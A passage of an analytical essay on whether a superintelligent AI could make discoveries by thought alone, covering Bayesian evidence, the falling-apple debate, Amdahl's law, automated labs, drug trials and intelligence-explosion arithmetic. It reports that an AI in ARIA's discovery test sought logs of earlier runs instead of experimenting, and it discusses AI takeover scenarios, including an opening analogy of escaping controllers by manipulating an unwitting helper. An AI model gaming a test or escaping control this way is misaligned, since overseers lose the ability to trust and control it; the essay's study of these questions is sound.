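The people in the story have far more time to think than the aliens do, but they do not rely on thought alone. They have to revise their theory heavily after seeing the third grid. To escape the aliens' control, they read the aliens' physics papers, which draw on experiments the aliens did, get laboratories to make proteins for them, and pay an unsuspecting alien to mix the vials.

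### What evidence can separate

A Bayesian reasoner gives each theory a probability and changes it as evidence comes in. For two theories A and B, Bayes' rule is

odds after the data = odds before the data × P(data if A is true) / P(data if B is true).

If both theories make the data equally probable, the fraction is 1 and the odds stay where they were, however long the reasoner thinks.

Suppose an AI prefers simple theories and starts out favouring Newton over Einstein by 1,000 to 1. For an apple falling near the ground, the two theories' predictions differ by less than one part in a billion. No webcam could detect that difference, so the odds stay at 1,000 to 1 whether the AI sees three frames or three million. Then suppose it gets a photograph of the stars around the Sun during a total eclipse. Einstein's theory predicts that light grazing the Sun bends by 1.75 arcseconds, about a two-thousandth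 of a degree. Newton's predicts half as much, if light consists of ordinary particles. If astronomers measure 1.7 arcseconds from the photograph, with a standard error of 0.2, that result is about 4,800 times more probable under Einstein's theory than under Newton's. After this one photograph, the odds are nearly 5 to 1 in favour of Einstein.

The number of possible outcomes sets a second limit. Ten yes-or-no results can come out in 2¹⁰, or 1,024, ways, so they can separate at most 1,024 theories that each make definite predictions. In general, k such results can separate at most 2ᵏ theories.

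Yudkowsky accepts this limit, writing that one more bit cannot be expected to eliminate more than half of the remaining probability. Suppose the bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question, and the reasoner expects a "yes" with probability p. A "yes" eliminates theories with a total probability of 1 − p, and a "no" eliminates theories with a total of p. The average eliminated is therefore p(1 − p) + (1 − p)p, or 2p(1 − p), which is never more than a half. A very surprising answer would eliminate almost all of the probability, but it adds little to the average because it is rare.

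He replies that the limit is so high that it hardly matters. A single webcam image contains millions of bits, which could in principle distinguish between more theories than anyone could ever write down. His count is right, but the eclipse example shows that the bits must also be about something on which the theories differ. Millions of bits about an apple's colour and position can't distinguish between two theories that make the same predictions about apples.

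### The falling-apple debate

*Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* (2023), by a computational physicist who writes as titotal, examines the passage. The essay accepts that an AI would learn a lot from the first few images. If the apple turns slightly between two frames, points near its centre move further across the picture than points near its edge, which suggests a solid object in three dimensions. A third frame suggests acceleration. Each later frame adds less information than the one before.

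In Newton's theory, all masses attract one another, but a webcam video of two apples falling side by side does not show them visibly approaching each other. If each apple weighs 100 grams and they are half a metre apart, the force between them is about 2.7 × 10⁻¹² newtons. Alone in a vacuum, each would move about a nanometre in ten seconds. (titotal's figure is roughly ten times smaller because of an arithmetic error, which does not affect the argument.) A gentle breeze pushes on an apple several billion times harder. When Henry Cavendish measured such a force in the 1790s, he needed heavy lead balls, a delicate balance and an enclosure to keep out draughts.

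The AI could still suppose that something very heavy lies below the picture, but that object would have to be about 25 orders of magnitude heavier than anything in view. There are simpler explanations. The camera might be in an accelerating spaceship, or objects might just speed up downwards. To find that gravity weakens with the square of distance, the AI would have to see it weaken. Over a one-metre fall, the weakening changes the apple's position by about 50 nanometres, which is about 1/20,000 of the width of a pixel if the image is a thousand pixels high.

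titotal also played a trick on the reader. The two pictures in the essay, an apple and some grass, came from computer graphics, and the software behind them contained neither Newton's gravity nor Einstein's.

These arguments refute a stronger claim than the one Yudkowsky made. titotal reads him as saying that the AI would give general relativity a fairly high probability. titotal also mentions a weaker reading, in which the AI merely writes the theory down among many others, but sets it aside because a monkey at a typewriter could do the same and what matters is whether the AI could use what it had learned. I think that is fair as a point about power, because a theory that the AI can't tell apart from competing theories is not much help to it.

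The replies under the essay focused on which theory is simpler. One commenter pointed out that an inverse-square law fits Newton's and Einstein's theories equally well, so anyone who prefers Newton's needs a reason other than the data. Einstein's equations fit on one line for a reader who already knows the mathematics of curved spaces. titotal answered that Newton's law takes fewer symbols and much less computing, and the commenter replied that a law can be simple to state but hard to compute with. titotal then agreed that general relativity may be the simplest theory for someone who knows what Einstein knew, including the laws of electromagnetism, but three frames of an apple do not supply that knowledge. The commenter declined to defend the claim about three frames.

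Another commenter noted that the AI's theory must explain the camera, the planet and the apple as well as gravity, and that describing them takes far longer than stating the laws. An AI that prefers short explanations overall might accept more complicated laws if they allowed a simpler account of where the pictures come from.

A superintelligence would also have to find the right theory. Yudkowsky's ideal is Solomonoff induction, which considers every computer program that could have produced the data and gives shorter programs more weight. General relativity is on its list before the first frame arrives, but no real machine could go through the list. According to one commenter, Yudkowsky puts the laws of physics at only about 500 bits. There are more than 10¹⁵⁰ programs of that length, and Lloyd estimates that the whole universe has performed about 10¹²⁰ operations. Like Einstein, a superintelligence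 would need some insight that led it to the right theory quickly.

An AI trying to work out the law of gravity from webcam footage would learn more from a few months of the night sky than from any number of falling apples. Newton compared the apple with the Moon, which is sixty times further from the Earth's centre and accelerates towards it about 3,600 times more slowly. Since 3,600 is sixty squared, the comparison reveals the inverse-square law.

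### When the laws are known

An AI that can read the internet can look up general relativity instead of having to discover it. So in a follow-up essay, titotal asked how much an AI could do with the known laws of physics and no new experiments. The main example is the band gap, a range of energies that electrons in a material cannot have. It determines the colour of an LED and the light a solar cell can absorb.

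In principle, the band gap follows from Schrödinger's equation, which describes how electrons behave. But because every electron affects every other one, a full description of N electrons on a grid with K points in each direction needs about K³ᴺ numbers. For the 28 electrons in the smallest unit of table salt, with ten points in each direction, that is 10⁸⁴ numbers, more than there are atoms in the observable universe.

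Physicists use approximations instead. A fast one, LDA, treats the electrons as a smooth cloud, and its running time grows with the cube of the number of electrons. The running time of a more accurate one, GW, grows with the fourth power. The table shows the times if LDA takes one minute for 100 electrons on a supercomputer and the two methods differ only in how their running times grow.

| Electrons | LDA | GW |
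|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 minute | 100 minutes |
| 1,000 | About 17 hours | About 2 years |
| 10,000 | About 2 years | About 19,000 years |

LDA often gets the band gap wrong by a factor of two. Even the full version of GW is off by 8 per cent for diamond, one of the simplest crystals, and no current method guarantees an error below 1 per cent for every material. The band gap of an actual block of silicon also depends on its impurities and temperature, which someone has to measure.

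titotal concludes that there is a hard mathematical limit on the accuracy anyone can reach in a given time. Some such limit must exist, but these figures don't locate it. The 10⁸⁴ numbers belong to one way of describing the electrons, while the band gap is a single number, and a better method might reach it by a shorter route. One reader asked whether physicists left alone for a century would still be using GW on diamond, which seems unlikely. Others thought that an AI would avoid the hard calculation altogether. It could often do so by measuring: a laboratory can find a crystal's band gap by checking which colours of light it absorbs.

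The argument is stronger against long plans that have to work the first time. In one of Yudkowsky's scenarios, an AI designs self-copying nanomachines and orders the parts by email. titotal puts the chance that at least one step would need substantial experimentation above 99 per cent. That figure is a personal guess, and titotal doesn't conclude that an AI takeover is impossible. But errors build up when each calculation relies on the last, and engineers usually catch them by running experiments.

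### Mathematics needs no laboratory

Mathematicians can check a result without observing anything, so mathematics is where thinking alone should achieve most. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 is the best example so far. The hypothesis is that all the non-trivial zeros of the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers, lie on a single line. As Maier (2026) explains in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*, this gives the tightest possible bound on how much the number of primes up to a given size can differ from its expected value.

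The mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, released the proof as 17 million lines of code for the proof checker Lean, with a four-page note and no paper. Nobody could read that much code in a reasonable time, but Lean checks that each step follows from earlier ones, so people need only check that the final statement is the intended one. The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Dozens of people had compiled the code, two separate tools had matched its conclusion to the standard statement of the hypothesis, and several independent checkers had accepted the proof.

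*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) describes another check, which covered all 175,187 files and also confirmed a more general version of the hypothesis. The proof depends only on Lean's three standard axioms. Understanding the proof is taking longer than checking it. Rubinstein's guide for human readers, written with the help of three AI systems, had reached 265 pages by 22 November and still relied on thirteen statements it did not prove.

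The proof follows from axioms that mathematicians have had for about a century and results they had already published, but they had not found a way to derive the hypothesis from them. Only a few months earlier, Anthropic had reported that Claude tried the problem and failed, although it found a related new result. Like the Unique Games proof, this proof is evidence of headroom, in this case on a problem that the best mathematicians had worked on for generations.

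Fast thinking is unusually useful in mathematics, however. Burtsev, He and colleagues (2026), in *How AI is reshaping discovery in maths and physics*, note that software can now catch errors that would once have taken people months to find. An AI can try an idea, see it fail and try another, all on a computer. A physicist with a beautiful theory, by contrast, still has to find out whether it describes the world. In 1854 Bernhard Riemann introduced the curved geometries that Einstein later used, and he argued that only experience could show which geometry real space has.

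### What AlphaFold learned from experiments

Protein structure prediction lies between mathematics and laboratory science. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. Physicists have long known the laws that govern folding, but simulating it atom by atom is usually too slow. Biologists instead measured the shapes, for example by growing crystals of a protein and firing X-rays at them. Measuring one protein could take months or years. From 1971 they collected the results in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank.

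The 2020 version of AlphaFold learned from about 170,000 of these structures. It also compares a protein with its relatives in other species. If a change at one point in the chain tends to come with a matching change at another, the two points probably touch when the protein folds. In a blind contest that year, many of AlphaFold's predictions were about as accurate as laboratory measurements. DeepMind later published predictions for more than 200 million proteins, roughly a thousand times as many as experimenters had measured. Biologists can now often look up a shape they would once have spent months measuring.

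Readers of titotal's essay on chemistry raised AlphaFold as a counterexample, because someone could have used the same reasoning about impossible calculations to argue that no computer would predict how proteins fold. titotal replied that AlphaFold only shows that the limit for protein folding was higher than people thought, and that band gaps may be harder. Both points are reasonable, but AlphaFold also shows that a machine can avoid a calculation that is too long by learning the pattern from many measured answers. This works best where such answers exist. Programs that learn from LDA calculations instead of measurements tend to copy LDA's errors.

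AlphaFold has not replaced experiments altogether. It is less reliable for proteins with no natural relatives, and a protein's shape doesn't show whether a drug that binds to it will be safe. A more intelligent system might have learned as much from far fewer measured structures, but nobody knows how many would have been enough.

### How much is left in the data we have?

The advocates' best reply to people such as Pinker, who argue that knowledge needs observation, is that people have already made a vast number of observations and understood only some of them. In 1986 the information scientist Don Swanson read two sets of medical papers that did not cite each other. One set showed that fish oil makes blood flow more easily, and the other that patients with Raynaud's syndrome, which makes fingers go cold and numb, have unusually thick blood. Swanson suggested fish oil as a treatment. He got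 the idea from reading alone, but it took a later, small clinical trial to find out that fish oil helped some patients. An AI that has read every paper could look for such connections across all of them.

*DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, Smith and colleagues, 2026) tested how well AI systems discover laws that they can't look up. It used 22 simulated worlds with unfamiliar physics, such as invisible particles or forces that change over time. An AI placed test particles in a world, watched how they moved, and repeated this for a limited number of rounds. It then had to explain the law in words and write a program that predicted new motions. The best model, Claude Opus 4.7, passed 26 per cent of the worlds on a single attempt and half when given five.

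The researchers also ran a version in which the computer chose the experiments at random. The two strongest models did worse, so part of their skill was choosing what to observe. They failed mainly because they experimented too little. In one case, a model measured at too few moments to notice that a force varied over time. Thinking longer might have led it to take more measurements, but it would still have needed those measurements to detect the variation.

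*Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (2026) reports a similar test by ARIA, the British research funding agency. ARIA's AI system explored five invented worlds, each with about five hidden rules. With GPT-5.5, it found all five rules of the chemistry world, but no more than three in ecology, physics or genetics. Scores had risen sharply over the previous six months, and newer models have since overtaken those used in both tests, so the failures are weak evidence about the limits of future AI. In early runs, the AI sometimes looked for the logs of previous attempts instead of doing its own experiments. ARIA had to block this to keep the test fair, but outside a test, reading earlier results is a sensible way to learn, and the advocates expect a superintelligence to use the scientific literature in the same way.

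A more direct test would give an AI only what people knew before a famous discovery and see whether it makes the discovery too. Benrimoh, Harel and colleagues (2026) propose this in *The Einstein Test*, with a committee choosing the discovery in secret. The main difficulty is keeping later knowledge out. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes one way to look for leaks in models trained on old texts, by asking them about 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025 and checking their answers for knowledge of any that happened after their texts end.

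If an AI worked out general relativity from the physics of 1910, that would be strong evidence that it can do what Einstein did, but weaker evidence that it can make discoveries nobody has made yet. Einstein succeeded with the observations available to him, so the data for that problem were sufficient. For an unsolved problem, such as the cause of a disease, researchers may already have the data they need, or they may lack a measurement that nobody has thought to take.

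## How much does slow feedback hold back a faster thinker?

Even when researchers know which measurement they need, they may have to wait a long time for it. Amodei lists the speed of the outside world among the factors that limit intelligence, and an old result from computer engineering shows how much that speed matters.

### Amdahl's law

In 1967 the computer engineer Gene Amdahl pointed out that extra processors speed up only those parts of a program that a computer can divide among them. The same arithmetic applies to research. Suppose a project takes a time T, and thinking takes up a share p of it. Someone who thinks s times faster finishes the thinking in pT/s, but the rest still takes (1 − p)T. Dividing the old total by the new one gives

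speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s).

As s grows, p/s shrinks towards zero and the speed-up approaches 1/(1 − p). If thinking takes up 40 per cent of a project's time, no increase in thinking speed can make the project more than 1.67 times faster.

Suppose a ten-year project consists of four years of thought and six year-long experiments that must run one after another. The table shows how long the project takes if the total amount of thought stays the same.

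| | Six experiments | Three experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary thinking speed | 10 years | 7 years |
| 1,000 times faster | About 6 years | About 3 years |

Faster thinking saves four years at first, slightly more than skipping three experiments. After that, the thinking takes only a day and a half, so even a further million-fold increase in speed would save at most a day and a half. Choosing experiments better still saves a year for each one it makes unnecessary.

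A clever researcher might also run experiments at the same time instead of one after another. Suppose exactly one of 64 compounds kills a bacterium, and a test takes a year. She could test a mixture of 32 compounds, keep the half that must contain the right one, and continue halving, which would take six years. Alternatively, she could number the compounds from 0 to 63 in six-digit binary and make six mixtures, the first containing every compound whose first digit is 1, the second every compound whose second digit is 1, and so on. If she starts all six tests at once, she will know the right compound's number after a year, because each digit is 1 if the corresponding mixture killed the bacterium and 0 if it didn't.

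This works because she can choose every mixture before seeing any results. If two of the compounds worked, the results could point to a third that doesn't, and she would need another round of tests. The method also doesn't help when an experiment needs something the previous one produced, such as a new strain of mouse.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from the research group Forethought, argues that AI able to replace human researchers would probably bring a century of technological progress in less than a decade. It expects larger gains in mathematics and computer science than in particle physics or drug development, where experiments are slow or expensive. A single project can finish ten times sooner only if waiting for results took up no more than a tenth of the original time, or if the AI shortens the waiting too. Progress as a whole is less constrained, because more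 researchers could run more projects at once if there were enough laboratories, so more would finish every year even though each might take as long as before.

### Controlling a plasma without predicting it

Fusion reactors, like pinball tables, are easier to control than to predict if feedback is fast. In a tokamak, a doughnut-shaped reactor, the plasma is hotter than the core of the Sun, and magnetic coils keep it away from the walls. According to DeepMind's *Accelerating fusion science through learned plasma control*, the control system has to adjust the coil voltages thousands of times per second.

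Engineers often stretch the plasma vertically because this confines it better, but it also makes the plasma unstable, so any slight movement up or down grows exponentially. *A tutorial on inversion-based shape control with design application to NSTX-U* (Wai, Boyer and colleagues, 2026) gives sample growth rates of 5 to 20 per second for ITER, a very large reactor under construction in France, and 100 to 400 per second for DIII-D, a smaller one in San Diego. Large machines and thick walls slow the growth, because the moving plasma induces currents in the walls that resist its motion.

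At a rate of 100 per second, an error grows by a factor of e¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁴³, in one second. No measurement could be precise enough to predict the plasma's height that far ahead. But in one millisecond the error grows by only 10.5 per cent. If a controller measures the height every millisecond and the coils remove half the error each time, a one-centimetre error falls below a millimetre in four milliseconds.

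The controller can be very simple. According to Wai and colleagues, the most widely used and successful method pushes the plasma back in proportion to how far it has moved and how fast it is moving. This needs no long-range forecast and very little computing, but it must happen quickly. On the NSTX-U tokamak at Princeton, a delay of a tenth of a millisecond noticeably affects control.

*State-Space model-enabled Reinforcement Learning for magnetic configuration control on EXL-50U* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a neural network that learned by trial and error to control the plasma in a Chinese tokamak. The network computed its answers too slowly for the fastest control loop, so a conventional controller kept operating the coils that stop the plasma from drifting up or down.

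The conventional controller left room for improvement. In *Reinforcement learning for vertical position control on the EXL-50U spherical tokamak*, Xing, Ma and colleagues (2026) report that the plasma collapsed in 95 of 251 runs on this machine, and that vertical drift caused 77 per cent of the collapses. They built a neural network fast enough to control the plasma's vertical position. Its average error was typically 1 to 5 millimetres, about the same as the conventional controller's, but it used the coils less.

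Short forecasts can also help. Princeton Engineering (2024) describes an AI system that forecasts a different instability, a tear in the plasma's magnetic field lines, up to 300 milliseconds ahead. That is long enough for a controller to change the settings and avoid the tear.

The economists Millner and Heyen (2021) studied this trade-off with a mathematical model in *Prediction*. According to the American Economic Association's summary, accurate short-run predictions are much more valuable than long-run ones if decision-makers can adjust easily. It is easy to adjust a coil a thousand times a second, but a government can't move a dam every time the rainfall forecast changes. Long-range forecasts matter most in cases like the dam, where people also have the fewest chances to test them.

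### How long different fields wait

The times in this table are rough, and each field has exceptions.

| Field | Usual wait for a result | What sets the wait |
|---|---|---|
| Plasma control | Under a millisecond to a few milliseconds | Sensors, computers and coils |
| Software | Seconds to hours | Running the program and its tests |
| Laboratory biology | Hours to months | Chemical reactions and the growth of cells or animals |
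| Clinical trials | Months to years | Recruiting patients and the course of the disease |
| Institutions | Years to decades | Budgets, elections, construction and trust |

Some software work shows what AI can do when checking is fast and automatic. By October 2026 hobbyists were using AI to rebuild the source code of commercial video games from the finished programs, which used to take teams of volunteers years. TechSpot's *Decompilation on Steroids* (2026) explained that the task suits AI agents because a computer can check the result against the original. An agent can write code, compile it, compare it with the original game and try again without asking anyone. Nearly all of the volunteers' time had gone into thinking and typing, so by Amdahl's law an enormous speed-up was possible. On 15 October the hobbyist site decomp.dev announced that it was closing and, according to 404 Media, blamed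 AI for breaking the community side of the work.

### Laboratories that run themselves

Biologists can't usually check their ideas on a computer, but robots can shorten the time between experiments. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) describes a joint project with the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks, in which GPT-5 chose experiments and an automated laboratory carried them out. They were looking for a cheaper recipe for making proteins in a mixture of cell components instead of living cells. R&D World reports that the system ran 36,000 experiments in six months, or about 200 a day. The project's paper, *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, gives a cost per gram 40 per cent below the previous best, with 27 per cent more protein per litre. The test protein glows green, so a machine can measure the yield from its light,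 but most questions in biology are harder to answer.

In 2025 Milad Abolhassani's group at North Carolina State University found a way to collect more data from an automated laboratory while a reaction is still running. The laboratory makes quantum dots, tiny crystals whose colour depends on their size, by pumping chemicals through a narrow tube. It used to measure the product only after each reaction had finished. The new version varies the mixture continuously and takes a measurement every half second, which gives at least ten times as much data in the same time.

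Bai, Zhao and colleagues, in *Self-Building Labs*, go further and let an AI agent build the robot skills and control software that a new experiment needs. In one experiment, their system prepared quantum dots in 96 small wells and then kept them at 60 °C for eight hours. That averages five minutes per well, but the agent can't use the final results to plan the next batch until the full eight hours have passed. Running more wells at once would give it more data but wouldn't shorten the wait.

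A system with a fast feedback loop can also pursue a mistake. *AI智能体自主完成湿实验室闭环测试* (Zhang, 2026) describes a Google system that designs molecules, tests them with a liquid-handling robot and uses the results to plan the next round. In one search for molecules that recognise the protein myoglobin, it seemed to have found better candidates, but control experiments showed that they didn't really recognise myoglobin. The system changed its design rules and did better in the next round. Google calls it a research prototype, and scientists still check the plans and supervise the robots.

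Researchers are building systems that automate many kinds of experimental work. Chalmers' *Från hypotes och experiment till nya upptäckter* (2026) presents a robot scientist that proposes and evaluates experiments on yeast. Sisson's *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed* (2026) describes laboratories that work day and night on problems from battery chemistry to cancer therapies, and discusses whether people can trust them to get the science right.

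The need for practice also slows people who work by hand. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 novices eight weeks in a laboratory to attempt tasks modelled on the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. About half had only the internet, while the others could also use the leading AI models of mid-2025. Of the 77 people with AI, 4 (5.2 per cent) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). In the AI group, 69 per cent succeeded at growing cells, against 55 per cent of the others, but this difference narrowly missed statistical significance. They also succeeded about six days sooner. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, perhaps because sterile technique is easier to learn by watching someone do it.

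So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. If AI had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, the trial would have had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting the effect. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks, their best estimate was that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.6. Newer models have since surpassed the ones they tested. The trial is good evidence that models with high scores on biology questions did not quickly turn beginners into skilled laboratory workers in 2025, but much weaker evidence about what a superintelligence could do with robots or trained staff.

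### Why drug trials take years

AI can speed up one stage of a project and leave the next as slow as before, as it did with rentosertib, a drug for a fatal scarring of the lungs. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose the target protein and design the molecule, and had a candidate after about eighteen months. The company published a trial of 71 patients in June 2025, more than three years after human testing began. Patients on the highest daily dose gained an average of 98 millilitres of lung capacity in twelve weeks, while those on a placebo lost an average of 20. The result is promising, but the groups were small, and large trials for this disease usually follow patients for a year.

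Suppose a drug typically spends five years in the laboratory and seven in trials and review. If AI did all the laboratory work instantly, the drug would still take seven years to reach patients, a speed-up of only 1.7 times. But about nine in ten drugs that enter human trials fail, so companies start roughly ten trial programmes for each drug that succeeds. An AI that raised the success rate from 10 to 20 per cent would cut that to about five. As in the ten-year project, choosing better experiments could matter more than thinking faster.

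Trials can also be quicker than usual. In January 2020 Moderna settled on the design of its COVID-19 vaccine within two days of the virus's genome becoming public. The next eleven months went mostly on testing and manufacture, and American regulators authorised the vaccine that December. Most vaccines take many years. Companies were far faster this time because they overlapped stages they would normally run in sequence, and made doses before they knew whether the vaccine worked.

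Moderna's main trial also had about 30,000 participants. It could produce a result once roughly 150 of them had fallen ill, which would have taken about half as long with twice as many people. But more participants would not speed up the discovery of a side effect that takes five years to appear.

Sometimes doctors can measure an early sign instead of waiting for the final outcome. Trials of HIV drugs became much shorter once researchers knew that the amount of virus in the blood predicts who will become ill. But an early sign can mislead. In the 1980s doctors gave heart-attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, because patients who had them were more likely to die. When a large trial compared two of these drugs with a placebo, patients on the drugs died more than twice as often. A superintelligence might have suspected the danger from existing evidence, but someone would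 still have had to follow patients long enough to confirm it.

### Implementation and slow adoption

Some advocates expect superintelligence to make economies grow by 10 or 20 per cent a year. The political scientist Francis Fukuyama, in *Superintelligence Isn't Enough*, replies that growth today isn't limited by a shortage of intelligence. His main example is clean water. Engineers already know what a good city water system looks like, but residents don't want higher bills, water workers fear losing their jobs, shopkeepers object to torn-up streets, and the finance minister has other priorities. In some cities, armed gangs sell water at extortionate prices and will fight to keep the business. Fukuyama grants that a superintelligent machine may understand these obstacles, but writes that "it will have no way of overcoming them."

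People have overcome these obstacles, though. In 1993 Phnom Penh's water authority was losing 72 per cent of its water to leaks and theft. Under a new director, Ek Sonn Chan, it installed meters, made powerful customers pay and cut its losses to about 6 per cent. Fukuyama is right that knowing about pipes was not enough. The director needed political backing and foreign money, and the work took well over a decade. But he also needed skill at bargaining and organising, which a superintelligence could have. Sometimes a new technology makes the political fight unnecessary, as when mobile phones gave millions of people in poor countries a telephone without anyone first reforming the state company that ran the landlines.

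Narayanan and Kapoor make a broader case for slow change. They distinguish between progress in AI methods, the development of useful products, and adoption, which they expect to happen only as fast as people and organisations change their habits. They compare this to the adoption of electricity. Early factories replaced a central steam engine with a large electric motor but kept the shafts and belts that carried power to every machine, so they gained little. The big gains came decades later, when owners gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building around the flow of work. In medicine and other fields where mistakes are dangerous, organisations also have to watch a new system work on a small scale before they rely on it.

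This history may overstate the delay for AI. An AI worker that can use email and ordinary software doesn't need a new building, and a new company can organise itself around AI from the start. Software developers adopted AI quickly, partly because they can test its work in minutes. Hospitals can't test it that quickly, so Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is stronger there.

Slow adoption would do little to restrain a hostile AI, and slow institutions could even make rapid progress more dangerous. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* compares a tenfold acceleration of technology to living through the twentieth century while awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. At that pace, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours.

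### Can simulation replace waiting?

Fusion research suggests that Fukuyama's claim that no superintelligence could simulate material objects well enough to spare designers the cycle of trying, failing and revising is also too strong. Guo and colleagues trained their plasma controller entirely in simulation, and it worked on the real machine without further tuning, controlling the plasma for up to 650 milliseconds. Google DeepMind (2025) has built a fast plasma simulator called TORAX and is working with the company building SPARC, a compact tokamak meant to produce more fusion power than it takes to run. Engineers can use a simulator to test ways of running such a reactor before it exists.

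As Kelly argued, a simulation is fast because it leaves things out. Guo and colleagues could have used more accurate equations, but solving them millions of times would have taken too long, so they chose a simpler model that treats the plasma as a rigid object. It reproduced the plasma's current and horizontal position well but was less accurate about its height. They knew this only because they had measurements from an earlier run to compare it with. A better thinker could choose more wisely what to leave out, and would need fewer real runs to check the choice.

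### Robots that build robots

The advocates' most ambitious proposal is to expand the physical economy by having robots build more laboratories, power stations and factories, including factories that make robots. In *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of Forethought estimate how fast this could happen. They think AI could first raise physical output tenfold within a few years by directing human workers. Robots would then replace the workers, and the robots and factories together could copy themselves about once a year using current physical technology. Eventually, molecule-sized machines might copy themselves in days or weeks. In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill discuss the case for weekly doubling and the natural resources that might limit it.

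A simple calculation shows what yearly doubling requires. Suppose that each year an automated economy produces goods worth y times its stock of machines and buildings, puts a share r of them into new machines and buildings, and loses a share d of the stock to wear. The stock then grows at a rate of

g = ry − d,

and doubles in ln 2/g years. If output each year is worth as much as the whole stock (y = 1), 80 per cent of it goes into expansion and 10 per cent of the stock wears out, g is 0.7 and the doubling time is about one year. In rich countries today, a year's output is worth only about a third of the stock. With the other numbers unchanged, doubling would then take just over four years.

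Yearly doubling therefore depends on getting much more out of each machine, for example by running factories day and night with cheap robot labour. It also requires AI that can do all the mental work, robots that can do all the manual work, and owners who reinvest most of the output. AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* reaches a similar doubling time, about one year, by a different method. It uses the American government's input-output tables, which record what every industry buys from every other, to calculate how fast a fully automated economy could grow. Opening a mine to supply the copper a factory needs often takes more than a decade, and the tables don't include that delay.

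Forethought's estimate of days or weeks rests on weaker evidence. Manufacturers usually get better at making something as they make more of it, and Davidson and Hadshar assume that this would continue far beyond present experience. They also cite bacteria, which can double in under an hour. Physics therefore allows fast copying, but bacteria copy only themselves, from nutrients they find around them. Nobody has built a machine that copies itself that fast and can also make whatever its owner wants.

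Fast growth would soon meet hard limits. The sunlight that reaches the Earth carries about 9,000 times as much power as people now use. An economy that doubled its energy use every year would need all of it after about thirteen years. At 10 per cent growth a year, energy use would take about 95 years to reach that point, although Fukuyama warns that even this rate would soon exhaust the planet's resources. Land, water or metals could run short earlier, and greater efficiency could postpone these limits. Still, energy use would double thirteen times before it reached the sunlight limit, which would be enough growth to transform the world.

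Actual robot production is growing more slowly. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* finds that it doubles about every three years on average. At that rate it grows tenfold in ten years, compared with a thousandfold if it doubled every year. Output can't rise much above the current trend until companies have built new factories. For humanoid robots, the main bottleneck is high-precision reducers, the gears that turn a motor's fast spin into slow, forceful movement at a joint. Current supply is enough for about 500,000 humanoids a year, roughly thirty times current production. Epoch AI expects that ceiling to rise as suppliers respond to demand, but making a million humanoids next year would require the extra gear factories to be nearly finished already.

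## Can AI research speed itself up without waiting for the physical world?

AI researchers can do a great deal on the chips their company already runs, while robot makers have to wait for gear factories. To test whether a new training method works, a researcher writes some code, trains a small model with the method and compares the scores, which may take an afternoon or a few weeks. A better AI can also help with the next round of AI research, whereas a better drug can't help design the next drug.

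AI research is therefore the advocates' strongest case. If AI can improve its own algorithms on a roughly fixed stock of chips, progress could accelerate without new mines, factories or clinical trials. This acceleration is called a software intelligence explosion. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* considers what would happen once AI systems could replace anyone who does AI research from a computer. Nobody has built such systems yet. According to the *Technical primer* published by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) in November 2026, AI systems propose and test their own ideas in some projects, but people still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue.

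### Returns on reinvested thinking

I. J. Good thought that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow once a machine could design better machines. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) treats this as an open question about returns on investment, asking how much thinking ability an AI gains when it uses its thinking to improve itself.

He illustrates the question with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons that can split other atoms. Each neutron leads on average to k new ones, and the reaction grows if k is above 1 and dies out if k is below 1. In Fermi's reactor k was 1.0006, and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes. It grew that slowly only because about 0.6 per cent of the neutrons came out late. If k had been 1.0006 without counting the late ones,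 the number would have doubled every tenth of a second.

How soon a return arrives therefore matters as much as how large it is. An AI that needs a new chip factory for each improvement would wait years for its returns, while one that rewrites its own software might wait days. One difference Yudkowsky mentions between an AI and uranium is that an AI might look for a way around whatever is slowing it down, whereas uranium bricks will not push a control rod back out.

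He then describes what might happen at different values of k. Suppose performance grows only with the logarithm of the work invested. An AI that invests a million units of work gets back about 14, the natural logarithm of a million. If it reinvests the million plus those 14, it gets back about 14 again, so the process fizzles. If k is slightly above 1, AI gradually speeds up the world economy, as earlier technologies did. If k is well above 1 and the returns come quickly, one AI might race ahead of everyone else.

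Yudkowsky's argument for high returns starts from evolution. Our ancestors did not need ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so later gains in intelligence were not enormously harder than earlier ones. People also could never use their discoveries to enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons, as an AI could. He calls this version of the argument "incredibly oversimplified". It is some evidence against the fizzle, but it is weak evidence about how hard the next improvement in an algorithm will be, because natural selection and engineering face different obstacles.

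Forethought works with a quantity that researchers can try to estimate. Let r be the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research done so far doubles. Software efficiency here means how much AI work a given chip can do. Suppose AI does all the research and chips are fixed. After one doubling of efficiency, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so the work goes twice as fast. But the next doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the last one, because the easy improvements are gone. The time each doubling takes therefore changes by a factor of

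2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1).

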